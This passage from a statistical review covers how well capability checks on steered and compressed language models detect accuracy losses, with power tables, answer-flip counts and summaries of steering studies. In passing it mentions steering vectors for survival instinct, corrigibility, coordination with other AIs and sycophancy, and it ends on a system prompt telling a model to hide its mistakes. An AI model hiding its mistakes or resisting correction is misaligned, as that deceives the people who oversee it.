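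For an unpaired comparison at 70% accuracy, the whole numerator is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. For a paired one, Zhuang and colleagues replace it with the flip rate ρ, which errs slightly on the cautious side and leaves a formula short enough to remember:

δ ≈ 2.8 √(ρ / n)

The table applies both to four sizes of test, the largest of which is MMLU's standard test set. All figures are in percentage points.

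| Questions | 95% margin on one score | Minimum detectable effect, unpaired | Minimum detectable effect, paired (10% of answers flip) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.0 | 18 | 9 |
| 500 | ±4.0 | 8 | 4 |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 | 6 | 3 |
| 14,042 | ±0.8 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

The 10% flip rate is an assumption that a researcher should check against the data. If 25% of answers flip, the loss a paired comparison can miss rises from 9 points to 14 with 100 questions, and from 4 points to 6 with 500. Stronger steering probably flips more answers, so a sample that is large enough for weak steering may be too small for strong steering.

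If 10% of answers flipped, the smallest loss a paired comparison could reliably detect would be about 7 points with the 171 questions in a study called Auto Steer, and about 4 points with the 570 questions Panickssery and colleagues used to check contrastive activation addition.

Miller runs the formula in the other direction and concludes that finding a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions, so new tests should have at least 1,000. (There is a slip in the arithmetic. His assumptions, two sets of evenly spread scores with a correlation of 0.5, give ω² = 1/12 and not the 1/9 he uses, which brings the number down to about 727. The advice is sensible either way.)

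A test may be easier to judge by its chance of detecting one particular loss. Suppose steering lowers a model's true accuracy from 70% to 65%.

| Questions | Chance of a significant result, unpaired | Chance of a significant result, paired (10% of answers flip) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12% | 36% |
| 500 | 39% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 67% | over 99% |

An unpaired check with 100 questions fails to detect the loss nearly nine times in ten. In about a quarter of such checks, the steered model would score at least as well as the baseline. Only drops of about 13 points or more are significant with 100 questions, so the checks that detected the loss would show it as more than twice its true size.

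### When the difference is not significant

Papers usually report that an intervention caused "no significant difference" on a general test, which does not show that the intervention did no harm, though readers tend to take it that way. A significance test can provide evidence against the assumption of no difference but never for it, as Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence* to biologists, who make the same mistake. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024) point out in *Replication of null results* that a small enough sample will almost always give a non-significant result. Researchers running a capability control usually hope to find no damage, so they have an incentive to test less.

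A non-significant result can be good evidence that an intervention is harmless, provided that the test had high power. Suppose that, before the test, an intervention seems equally likely to be harmless or to lower accuracy by 5 points. A harmless intervention gives a non-significant result 95% of the time. With 100 questions and no pairing, a harmful one does so 88% of the time, so a non-significant result raises the probability that the intervention is harmless only from 50% to 52%. With 500 questions and pairing, a harmful one does so only 5% of the time, and the same result raises the probability to 95%. In research on models that learn from their own output, *Phantom Gains* (2026) asks authors to state a test's power whenever they report that it found no effect.

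Zhuang and colleagues tested four models before and after quantization, which saves memory by storing a model's weights with fewer bits and, like a safety intervention, may damage the model. They used 500 questions from each of four benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag. The 16 changes in score ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 1.0. If 10% of answers flipped, a test of this size could reliably detect only changes of 4 points or more, so all 16 changes are too small to distinguish from chance. They recommend describing such a result as "not power-distinguishable at this sample size" instead of calling the effect small.

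They couldn't check whether 10% of answers flipped, because they had not saved the answers to individual questions. This matters for the largest loss, 3.2 points for the model OPT-2.7B on the WinoGrande test. If only 5% of answers flipped, the minimum detectable effect would be 2.8 points, and the loss would exceed it.

The smaller losses also hint at real damage. The two largest models each lost between 0.4 and 0.8 points on all four benchmarks. If the eight results were independent, all of them would be losses by chance once in 256 times, but they aren't independent, because four come from each model. A true loss of about half a point is quite plausible, and a single 500-question test could not have detected it.

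The study of repetition loops by Lazaridis and colleagues is a more typical case. They used five tests while developing their edits to Gemma 4's weights, and also ran three new tests with 500 questions each. These are the results for HellaSwag.

| Gemma 4 model | Before the edit | After the edit | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 50.0% | 49.4% | −0.6 (−6.8 to +5.6) |
| E4B | 67.6% | 68.2% | +0.6 (−5.2 to +6.4) |
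| 26B | 71.4% | 72.2% | +0.8 (−4.8 to +6.4) |
| 31B | 75.6% | 75.8% | +0.2 (−5.1 to +5.5) |

The changes are tiny, but each interval extends roughly 6 points either way, so the data are compatible with a loss of 5 points in any of the four models. Lazaridis and colleagues acknowledge that the runs "have limited precision" and that paired intervals would be narrower. In their introduction, however, they write of preserving broader performance, which is a stronger claim than these intervals can support.

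Pairing might have changed one of their conclusions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the edited E2B model lost 3.4 points, with an unpaired interval from −8.4 to +1.6. If 10% of its answers flipped, the paired interval would run from about −6.2 to −0.6 and exclude zero. One such result among 12 comparisons could still be luck, but E2B is also the model that got worse at producing complete lists, such as all the chemical elements. It supplied 79.5% of the items before the edit and 69.5% after it.

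### Where the formulas are overconfident

The intervals above rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. With few questions, the approximation is poor. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tens of thousands of small tests with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The simulated accuracies were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the approximation is worst near the two ends, so the shortfall is probably smaller for a model that scores 70%.

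The ordinary formula gives absurd results when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If a model gets 20 questions out of 20 right, its standard error is zero and its interval runs from 100% to 100%. Wilson's interval for the same data runs from 84% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend it, along with Bayesian intervals, which start by treating every accuracy as equally likely and then update on the answers. Both methods take a line or two of code for a single score, although the paired version of the Bayesian method takes more. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately don't name a number of questions above which the ordinary formula becomes safe, because the number depends on the case.

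A paired control runs into this problem sooner than its number of questions suggests, because only the answers that flip carry information about the change. In the earlier example with 100 questions, steering broke eight answers and fixed three, so 11 flipped. The exact calculation is the same as for 11 tosses of a fair coin. If steering were equally likely to fix or break an answer, a split at least this uneven would happen 23% of the time, so the loss of 5 points is unremarkable. If no answers flip, the paired formula gives a standard error of zero, which can be mistaken for proof that the intervention is harmless.

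### More answers from the same questions

Steering studies can collect many answers from few questions. For example, asking a model the same 100 questions while steering each of seven behaviours at eight strengths produces 5,600 answers. Treating these as separate observations gives a standard error of 0.6 points for a score of 70%. But if most settings leave most answers unchanged, the 56 answers to each question are nearly identical, and the real standard error is still near 4.6 points. If few of the 100 questions happen to need the damaged ability, the test will miss the damage at every setting.

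Miller warns against pooling repeated answers in this way. The remedy is to average each question's scores first, then calculate the standard error from the 100 averages. The standard error also needs adjusting when different questions share a source. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured the effect with GSM-Symbolic, a set of grade-school mathematics problems in which each template produces many variants. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The ordinary formula gave confidence intervals of the same width in both cases, but with ten templates they contained the true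 score only 51% of the time.

Survey statisticians have long had a formula for this. If each source supplies V questions and ρ_s is the correlation between the scores on two questions from the same source, clustering multiplies the variance by

1 + (V − 1)ρ_s

In Qiu's data ρ_s was about 0.74, so with ten variants per template the factor is 7.7, and the 100 problems gave about as much information as 13 independent ones. The reduction is much smaller when problems within a group are less correlated. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, the typical correlation within a project was only about 0.03.

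The loop counts in Lazaridis and colleagues' study show the same thing with repeated prompts. They tested their edits on six new prompts, each with eight random seeds and the model's reasoning mode on or off, for 96 replies per model. For the E4B model, the edit cut the share of looping replies by 16.7 percentage points. The interval for that reduction runs from 8.3 to 25.0 if the 96 replies are treated as independent, but from −2.1 to 49.0 if it also allows for the choice of those six prompts. Because the wider interval includes zero, the result is firm evidence only about those six prompts, not about list-making in general.

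Reusing questions also introduces a bias when researchers choose a steering strength by its measured side effects. If they pick the setting with the smallest drop among eight, that drop is partly luck, and the loss on new questions will tend to be larger. Testing the chosen setting again on questions not used to choose it removes this bias.

### Damage in one subject

An average over many subjects can hide severe damage to one of them. Suppose an intervention erased everything a model knew about one of MMLU's 57 subjects, so that its accuracy there fell from 70% to the 25% expected from guessing. If the subjects were of equal size, the overall score would drop by 45/57, or about 0.8 points. A paired comparison on all 14,042 questions could only just detect this drop, and one on 500 questions would almost certainly miss it.

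Small tests contain too few questions to assess each subject separately. With ten questions per subject, the unpaired formula gives a minimum detectable effect of 57 points, which is more than the 45 that the model could lose. The normal approximation is very poor at that size, but it is still safe to conclude that a table of 57 subject scores based on ten questions each is mostly noise. *PolyRoute* (2026), which tests how well models route requests in 12 languages, has about 26 questions per language. It calculates that with 25% disagreement between two systems, a gap would have to reach 34 points to be detectable at a stricter 1% significance level, so it does not rank systems within a language.

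Testing many subjects also produces false alarms. At the 5% level, a harmless intervention would seem to cause a significant change in about three of the 57 subjects. The standard correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises each subject's minimum detectable effect by about half. For a subject with 100 questions and 10% of answers flipping, the minimum rises from 9 points to 13.

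A researcher can avoid much of this problem by choosing in advance the few subjects an intervention is most likely to harm and using every available question in them. For a model trained to know less about pathogens, testing medicine and the neighbouring parts of biology in full is better than asking ten questions in each of MMLU's 57 subjects.

### Failures too rare to appear

Some kinds of damage ruin only a few answers. Suppose steering makes a model produce gibberish in one reply out of 50. A researcher who reads 100 replies has a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of seeing no gibberish, and may then report that steering causes none.

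When a failure never appears in n independent trials, the largest rate that is still compatible with the data at 95% confidence is the r that solves

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

For n = 100, r is 2.95%, and in general it is close to 3/n. A model with no failures in 100 replies could therefore have a true failure rate of almost 3%, or about 30,000 failures in a million replies. To lower the limit to 0.1%, a researcher needs about 3,000 replies without a failure. The same rule applies to the paired control in which no answer flipped. With 100 questions, the true flip rate could be up to 3%, and accuracy could fall by the same amount if every flip were a loss.

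A few hundred replies can show that a failure is rare in a steered model, but they are too few to show whether steering made it more common. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates the power of eight safety test suites to detect a halving of the rate of harmful replies from 1% to 0.5%. HarmBench, with 400 prompts, has a power of 19%, and even the largest suite, with 2,100, reaches only 59%. Reaching 80% would take about 4,670 prompts for each of the two models being compared in an ordinary two-sided test. The same calculation applies to a capability failure whose rate steering doubles from 0.5% to 1%.

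### The case for small checks

Small tests can miss small losses, but they are still worth running because they take little compute and easily catch an intervention that destroys a model's ability. When Zhang and colleagues applied one method's steering vectors at every token, the model's accuracy fell from 70% to the level of random guessing. A 25-question test would detect a drop that large about nine times in ten. Researchers comparing hundreds of steered versions could use a short test to discard the broken ones, then run the full test only on those they intend to recommend.

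*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) used the results of hundreds of models on full benchmarks to measure how often a small subset of the questions ranks two models correctly. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, ten carefully selected questions were enough to rank two models more than 4 points apart. When the models were 2 points apart, no set of ten ranked them correctly more than 65% of the time, while 500 random questions did so over 90% of the time.

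These results are more encouraging than the minimum detectable effects above, mainly because the standard is lower. Yauney and colleagues count a test as reliable at a given gap if it ranks the models correctly 80% of the time, where chance would give 50%. That requires a true difference of only 0.84 standard errors, compared with 2.8 for a significant result with 80% power. Ranking is a reasonable goal when choosing between two steering methods, but a claim that a method does no harm needs the higher standard.

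Averaging the probability that the model gives to the right answer, instead of counting right answers, can also make the estimate more precise without adding questions. Miller considers true-or-false questions on which that probability is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance of the probabilities is 1/12, but rounding each to right or wrong raises it to 1/4, so 100 questions scored by probability are as precise as 300 scored by accuracy. The gain will differ from test to test.

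For tests in which the model writes its answer, researchers can sample several answers to each question and average their scores. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from about 13 points to about 7. Sampling more than ten lowers it only slightly further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging repeated answers reduces only prediction noise, while pairing reduces data noise. When prediction noise is the larger of the two, averaging and then pairing can reveal differences several times smaller than would otherwise be detectable.

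Choosing questions selectively instead of at random is riskier for a capability control than for an ordinary ranking. The best method in Yauney and colleagues' comparison chooses questions by how well they predicted the results of up to 300 existing models. A steered model may be damaged in a way that none of those models was, and questions chosen to distinguish ordinary models might not detect the damage. Random selection doesn't rely on earlier models' results, and once samples reached about 250 questions, it ranked models about as well as the selective methods did.

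## Can accuracy stay level while many answers change?

Accuracy measures how many questions a model gets right, but not which ones, so two versions of a model can have the same score and still differ on much of the test. Counting the answers that flip from right to wrong or wrong to right shows how much they differ. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions before and after steering. If 100 answers flip from right to wrong and another 100 flip from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though 200 answers have changed.

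| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 640 | 60 | 700 |
| Wrong before | 58 | 242 | 300 |
| Total | 698 | 302 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls from 70.0% to 69.8%, a drop far smaller than the paired standard error of 1.1 points, yet 118 answers (11.8%) have flipped between right and wrong. The model may also have changed its answer on some of the 242 questions it missed both times, which the flip count doesn't include.

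Real models can come just as close to a perfect balance. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares models ranked next to each other on MMLU-Pro. Two of them, Qwen2.5-72B and QwentileSwap, scored 0.2 points apart on 12,032 questions. Only Qwen2.5-72B was right on 1,227 questions and only QwentileSwap was right on 1,200, so exactly one of the two was right on about a fifth of the test.

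### Flips in compressed models

Most of the evidence on flips comes from compression, which reduces the computing resources a model needs through methods such as quantization or deleting some of its weights (pruning). Before this work, *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defined a negative flip as a case that an old model got right and its replacement got wrong. *MUSCLE* (2024) found many negative flips in language model updates, especially when the new version was only slightly better.

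Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, applied the measure to compressed language models, counting answers that flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They tested Llama 2 and Yi chat models under six quantization schemes on seven tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag. In their summary of the results, accuracy stayed within about 2 points of the baseline while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only the mildest scheme, with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, caused almost no flips.

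Harder tests had more flips. One 4-bit scheme flipped 8% to 16% of answers on MMLU, but 3% to 6% on PIQA, an easier test of physical common sense. As Dutta and colleagues removed more of the last layers of Llama 2 13B, flips on MMLU rose almost linearly while accuracy hardly changed.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected published question-by-question results for 1,707 comparisons of a compressed model with its original. The median flip rate was 12%, and the median change in accuracy was 2.2 points. The two accuracies were identical in 145 comparisons, but answers had flipped in 128 of them. In the most extreme case, compression made 34 right answers wrong and 34 wrong answers right on an MMLU subject with 198 questions, though an exact tie is more likely by chance on a test that short. Most of the collection also consists of community-made compressions of 2023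 models, and the median flip rate was only 4.8% for a vendor's newer releases.

Singh's median flip rates, 14% on MMLU and 4.5% on HellaSwag, can replace the 10% assumed in the earlier power calculations. If steering flipped answers at these rates, a paired test with 500 questions could reliably detect a drop in accuracy of about 4.7 points on MMLU and 2.7 on HellaSwag.

Flips also make close rankings unreliable. Singh compared two 4-bit quantization methods, which both use a small sample of text to decide how to round the weights. Changing only that sample reversed which method scored higher in five of eight combinations of model and test. Steering vectors also depend on a sample of prompts, so a half-point lead of one steering method over another on MMLU might also reverse with a different sample.

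### Why gains and losses nearly cancel

A disturbance would probably break more answers than it fixes, because a decent model starts with more right answers than wrong ones. Also, on a four-option question, a wrong answer that changes at random becomes right only a third of the time.

Dutta and colleagues explain the near-balance by the answer margin, the difference in probability between the model's top two options. A small disturbance can swap the two only if the margin is small, and margins tend to be smaller when the model is wrong. For Llama 2 70B on MMLU, the margin averaged 0.76 for right answers and 0.43 for wrong ones. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

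That explains only part of the balance. Suppose the model had 600 right answers out of 1,000. It would lose 30 of them and change about 53 of its wrong answers. If a third of those became right, it would gain 18, and accuracy would fall by 1.2 points. Accuracy would stay level only if 57% of the changed wrong answers became right. Dutta and colleagues note that the actual share is above a third because the remaining options aren't equally likely. This makes sense, since a model that gives two options similar probabilities and picks the wrong one often has the right one in second place.

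Gains and losses don't have to balance, however. Another of their schemes changed 36% of Yi-34B's right answers on MMLU and 55% of its wrong ones. At those rates, a model with 70% accuracy would lose about 25 points and could regain at most 17. Small margins don't explain every loss either. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six model updates and found that the old version's low confidence only partly explained which right answers turned wrong, with a weaker link on harder tasks. Margins may predict flips better under steering, because a lightly steered model differs far less from its baseline than a new version does from the old one.

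### KL divergence and total variation

An answer flips only when one option overtakes another, so counting flips misses any change in probability that leaves the order intact. Two other measures compare the probabilities directly. If the baseline gives each possible next token a probability p and the altered model gives it q, then

TV = ½ Σ |p − q|

KL = Σ p ln(p/q)

where both sums run over all possible tokens. Total variation (TV) is the share of probability that has moved from some tokens to others, from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no overlap. KL divergence is also 0 for identical predictions, but it has no upper limit, because it grows very large when the altered model all but rules out a token that the baseline considers likely.

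In the earlier kettle example, steering lowered the probability of the right answer from 0.70 to 0.31, but that answer remained the model's first choice, so the item's flip count is zero. If all the tokens that aren't answer letters are grouped into one category, total variation is 0.41 and KL is 0.38.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared how often the most probable next token changed with the average total variation in 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 open models. The two were nearly equal, with a median ratio of 1.05 and 95% of the copies between 0.89 and 1.29. Felicio calls any such token change a flip, whether or not it affects a right answer, so "token change" is a better term.

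This near-equality has been observed in compression, but it isn't a mathematical law. Felicio proves the weaker claim that the top token can change only if the total variation at that position is at least half the baseline's margin. In the kettle example, the margin was 0.58, so a change required a total variation of at least 0.29. The total variation was 0.41, and the top token still didn't change.

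KL is harder to interpret because a token's chance of changing grows roughly with the square root of its KL, whereas reports give the average KL over many tokens. Suppose one compressed model has a KL of 0.5 on ten of 100 tokens and zero on the rest, for an average of 0.05, while another has a KL of 0.04 on every token. The second has the lower average, but its square roots add up to 20, compared with about 7 for the first, so it should change nearly three times as many tokens.

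Felicio measured how often KL ranks two model copies wrongly, using pairs whose rates of token change differed by at least 10%. The ranking was wrong in only 0.2% of cases when both copies came from the same model and processed the same text. The error rate rose to 8.1% with different texts and 10.8% with different models and texts, compared with 1.3% for total variation in that last case. KL is therefore reasonable for comparing steering strengths on one model and one set of questions, but poor for comparing figures from two papers.

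### Is a changed answer a worse one?

Some flips merely replace one guess with another. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) estimates how many. If a model has accuracy a before the change and a′ after it, on questions with k options, the share of answers that luck alone turns from right to wrong is

(1 − a)/(k − 1) × (1 − a′)

The first factor estimates the share of lucky right guesses, assuming that guesses are spread evenly across the options. In the example with 1,000 questions, the formula gives 3.0% of the questions, or 30 of the 60 losses, and the corresponding formula for gains gives 30 of the 58. The formula also assumes that the model makes a new guess each time. A lightly altered model will probably repeat many of its guesses, so the real number of flips due to luck should be lower.

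Dutta and colleagues argue that flips indicate worse writing. They tested the compressed models on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations in which GPT-4 rates the replies out of ten. Llama 2 70B scored 7.43 before compression and between 6.80 and 7.23 under the six schemes. They also read the replies and found clear mistakes. For example, when asked to list only books published after 1980, the 4-bit version included books from 1954 and left out books from 1997.

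GPT-4's ratings are too noisy to support the argument on their own. The scheme that caused almost no flips also lowered Llama 2 70B's rating by 0.2 points, and Llama 2 13B's rating rose by 0.3 points under a 4-bit scheme. The largest drop, 0.6 points, may well be real, but the smaller ones could easily be noise. Dutta and colleagues call their reading of the replies subjective and describe flips as only a warning that behaviour has changed.

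Felicio gives a stronger reason not to equate change with damage. On grade-school mathematics, two pruning methods gave Gemma 3 4B the same KL divergence from its baseline and changed nearly the same share of tokens, but one lowered accuracy by 33 points and the other raised it by 5. A control therefore needs to measure both flips and accuracy.

### Do these findings apply to safety interventions?

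Every flip is unwelcome in a compressed model, because the model is supposed to be a copy of its baseline. Steering is meant to change responses to some prompts, so a flip in a steered model points to a side effect only if the question is unrelated to the target behaviour. Ideally, steering would cause no flips on such questions.

Gains and losses may not cancel in the same way under steering. Felicio found that compression narrowed margins about as often as it widened them, much as random noise would, and warns that the results may not hold for fine-tuning. Steering is not much like noise, because it adds the same vector on every question. In tests on Gemma 3 4B, *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that a vector built to favour right answers instead favoured whichever answer was already more probable, even when it was wrong. A vector like that would widen margins and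 flip few answers, however much it changed the probabilities. Subtracting it might narrow margins and flip many answers.

The most detailed counts for steering come from Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. They steered three 32-billion-parameter models to be more or less confident. The steering started from 500 points where a model had just proposed an answer to a question from one of five tests, including MMLU-Pro. These are the results for Qwen 3 with the vector for higher confidence. Some counts are fractions because they are averages over four runs.

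| Steering strength | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unsteered rerun) | 3 | 7 | +0.8 |
| 0.1 | 6 | 5.75 | −0.1 |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 4.5 | −0.6 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 7 | −3.2 |
| 0.75 | 76 | 8 | −13.6 |

Mild steering flipped about as many answers as rerunning the unsteered model. Strong steering flipped many more, nearly all from right to wrong, so accuracy fell too. Accuracy did not stay level while many answers flipped at any steering strength. This is reassuring, but the set-up made flips unlikely because the model had already done most of its reasoning when the steering began. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) reports a similar pattern on 512 problems. Steering meant to improve reasoning corrected some answers and made others wrong, without a consistent net gain, and steering at more points mainly made more answers wrong.

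Neither study concerns safety. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) do have a safety aim in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They try to make models state in their written reasoning that the prompt contained a hint. With one kind of hint, steering made Gemma 3 12B start mentioning it in 15% of cases and stop mentioning it in another 15%, for a net gain of about one point. So even the intended effect can consist largely of changes that cancel. For accuracy, Nguyen and colleagues report only the net change, and the largest loss was 7 points, on MMLU. Li and colleagues likewise give only average scores for their steered models.

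Fine-tuning can also change many individual answers. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tested models repeatedly during fine-tuning and found that they answered up to 25% of a benchmark's questions correctly at some stage but incorrectly at the end. That fine-tuning was meant to improve reasoning, not safety.

No study of safety steering or safety training seems to have reported how many answers flip on an unrelated general test. The idea that many answers could change after a safety intervention while the MMLU score stays level therefore rests on an analogy with compression, and the one detailed count from steering gives it little support. Researchers who kept the individual answers from their MMLU checks could test the idea without rerunning any model.

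## What have capability checks on steered models found?

Researchers have run capability checks on steered models since 2023, usually at the steering strengths they recommend. The results range from almost no change to a drop to nearly chance accuracy.

### Small changes

Panickssery and colleagues ran the check that made steering appear to do little harm to general ability. They used a 570-question, two-option version of MMLU, on which Llama 2 13B Chat assigned the right answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering. The table lists the steered scores for each behaviour.

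| Behaviour | Vector subtracted (α = −1) | Vector added (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Corrigibility | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Hallucination | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Short-sightedness about rewards | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Survival instinct | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Sycophancy | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Refusal | 0.64 | 0.59 |

The changes were small. For every behaviour except refusal, subtracting the vector lowered the score by 0.02 to 0.06, while adding it made little difference or raised it slightly. For refusal, the effects were reversed. One guess is that some of these vectors make the model more or less willing to commit to an answer.

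The vectors did affect the model's answers at this strength. On questions about hallucination, α = 1 raised the probability of the hallucinating answer from 0.54 to 0.78. But the replies about eating only dessert came from the 7-billion-parameter model at α = 2 and −2, and the MMLU check covers only the larger model at half that strength. Panickssery and colleagues limited the range of strengths because larger values made the model's writing worse.

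Li and colleagues used the same kind of vector at α = 1.5 and −1.5 on six newer or comparable models. They checked three of their nine behaviours, which gives six steered versions of each model. They don't state the number of questions.

| Model | MMLU, unsteered | MMLU, steered | TriviaQA, unsteered | TriviaQA, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66.6% | 66.5–67.1% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Gemma 7B | 22.0% | 22.0% | 33.7% | 32.6–33.6% |
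| Llama 2 7B | 59.6% | 51.1–56.0% | 47.0% | 43.3–46.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.1% | 42.9–58.4% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.2% | 75.0–78.4% | 62.8% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7% | 81.1–81.4% | 64.2% | 64.2% |

The paper describes the largest changes as typically below 5 points, which is true of most models in the table. The exceptions are Llama 2 7B, which lost between 3.6 and 8.5 points on MMLU in all six versions, and Qwen2.5 7B, which gained up to 12.3. The Qwen gain is unlikely to reflect an increase in knowledge. The unsteered 7-billion-parameter model scored 20 points below the 3-billion-parameter version, so something other than knowledge, perhaps the format of its answers, was probably lowering its score, and some of the vectors happened to reduce that effect.

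The TriviaQA results for the Qwen models are suspiciously stable. All 24 scores, from six steered versions of each of four models, match their baselines to the decimal, yet the same vectors changed Qwen2.5 7B's MMLU score by as much as 12 points. Even mild steering should change a few answers when the model writes its own replies, so the vectors probably had no effect on the TriviaQA runs. If so, Li and colleagues' evidence that steering largely preserves general ability comes mostly from the MMLU scores of three Qwen models, which fell by at most 3.2 points.

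### Auto Steer

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) found far larger losses with Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. Given a request such as "be funny", the tool generates texts that do and don't fit it and looks for sparse-autoencoder features that distinguish them. It then chooses a value for each feature and returns a short list of edits to apply while the model runs.

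Auto Steer was tested with 14 requests on Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, using 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. The models had to reason in writing before answering. GPT-4o-mini rated each reply from 1 to 5 for coherence and for how well it fitted the request. The two comparison conditions were putting the request in the prompt as an ordinary instruction, and combining that instruction with Auto Steer.

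| | Unsteered | Instruction | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B:** accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Coherence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Fit to the request | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| **Llama-3.3-70B:** accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |
| Coherence | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Fit to the request | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 3.3 |

Losses of 18 and 12 points are well beyond what chance would produce, even with only 171 questions. It is less certain whether the models got worse at answering the questions or often failed to give a properly tagged answer. Sprejer and colleagues marked replies without one as wrong, and they note that incoherent replies tended to lack one. Missing answers would account for the entire loss if 28% of the smaller model's steered replies, or 14% of the larger model's, had no tagged answer and the rest were as accurate as before.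 The researchers don't report how many replies lacked one.

They also found that replies rated 1 for coherence were right 30–35% of the time, while those rated 5 were right 70–90%. They concluded that steering disrupts the reasoning itself. The scoring rule would produce some of that relationship even if steering had not damaged reasoning, and so would hard questions, which tend to get muddled answers from an unsteered model too. A garbled reply is still useless to someone using the model, whether or not the reasoning behind it was sound.

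Sprejer and colleagues conclude that a plain instruction gives the best overall balance. The instruction did not harm general ability, but it had almost no effect on the larger model, where the average fit to the request rose from 3.09 to 3.11. Many of the requests, such as being professional or analytical, already describe how a model answers exam questions. The comparison shows that Auto Steer considerably reduces general ability, but it gives little evidence about whether an instruction could achieve the same change with less harm.

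### Strength, scoring, behaviour or method?

Auto Steer differs from the milder checks in several ways, and no study has varied these differences one at a time. Some comparisons within and between the studies still help.

Accuracy varied widely with the behaviour requested. With Auto Steer on the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 61.4% for the request to be persuasive and 60.8% for being concise or diplomatic, but 33.3% for being emotional, 32.2% for humour and 24.7% for being educational. On the 70-billion-parameter model, a request to be motivational lowered accuracy to 36.3%. This spread, with the same tool, questions and scoring, is wider than the gap between the studies. The requests that lowered accuracy most were mainly for behaviours that the models hardly ever showed in exam answers, such as humour, so the edits may have had to be larger. A control that covers only behaviours a model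 already shows will therefore tend to find little loss of accuracy.

Steering without sparse autoencoders can also cause losses of this size. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* tests ordinary vector addition, among other methods, on Llama-3.3-70B, the larger of the two models in the Auto Steer study. Adding an honesty vector to every token lowered MMLU by about 13 points, and adding a compassion vector lowered it by about 7, compared with an average drop of 12 for Auto Steer.

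The same experiment suggests that steering strength is a cause. It scales each vector so that α = 1 moves activations by the average distance between those for wanted and unwanted replies. The vectors of Panickssery and Li are also average differences, so their steering strengths can be roughly compared with those in this experiment.

| Check | Model | α | Change on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | ±1 | −0.06 to +0.02 in average probability |
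| Li and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | ±1.5 | −3.6 to −8.5 points |
| Uniform compassion steering | Llama-3.3-70B | 2 | about −7 points |
| Uniform honesty steering | Llama-3.3-70B | 4 | about −13 points |

The losses grow with α, as expected if steering strength is the main cause. But α is only a rough way to compare strength across studies, because the vectors were made differently. Panickssery and colleagues built theirs from activation differences at a single answer letter and gave them all the same length, whereas the honesty and compassion vectors come from whole replies. The loss also depends on the model, since Qwen2.5 32B lost only about 1.5 points at the same α where Llama 2 7B lost up to 8.5. Sprejer and colleagues tested Auto Steer only at its default strength, so it isn't known whether a gentler setting would have kept most of the effect with a much smaller loss.

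Scoring probably accounts for part of the gap as well. A model answering by letter can't lose marks for a rambling explanation or a missing tag. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the same vectors lowered Gemma-2-9B's score by less than a point on MMLU but by nearly ten points on written arithmetic, which suggests that scoring could account for a large part of the gap.

### Steering only the tokens that need it

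If adding a vector to every token causes the damage, an obvious remedy is to leave most tokens unsteered. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* proposes two ways to do this. The operator uses the system prompt (a set of standing instructions) to instruct the model to hide its mistakes or be dismissive, and steering is meant to counteract that instruction.

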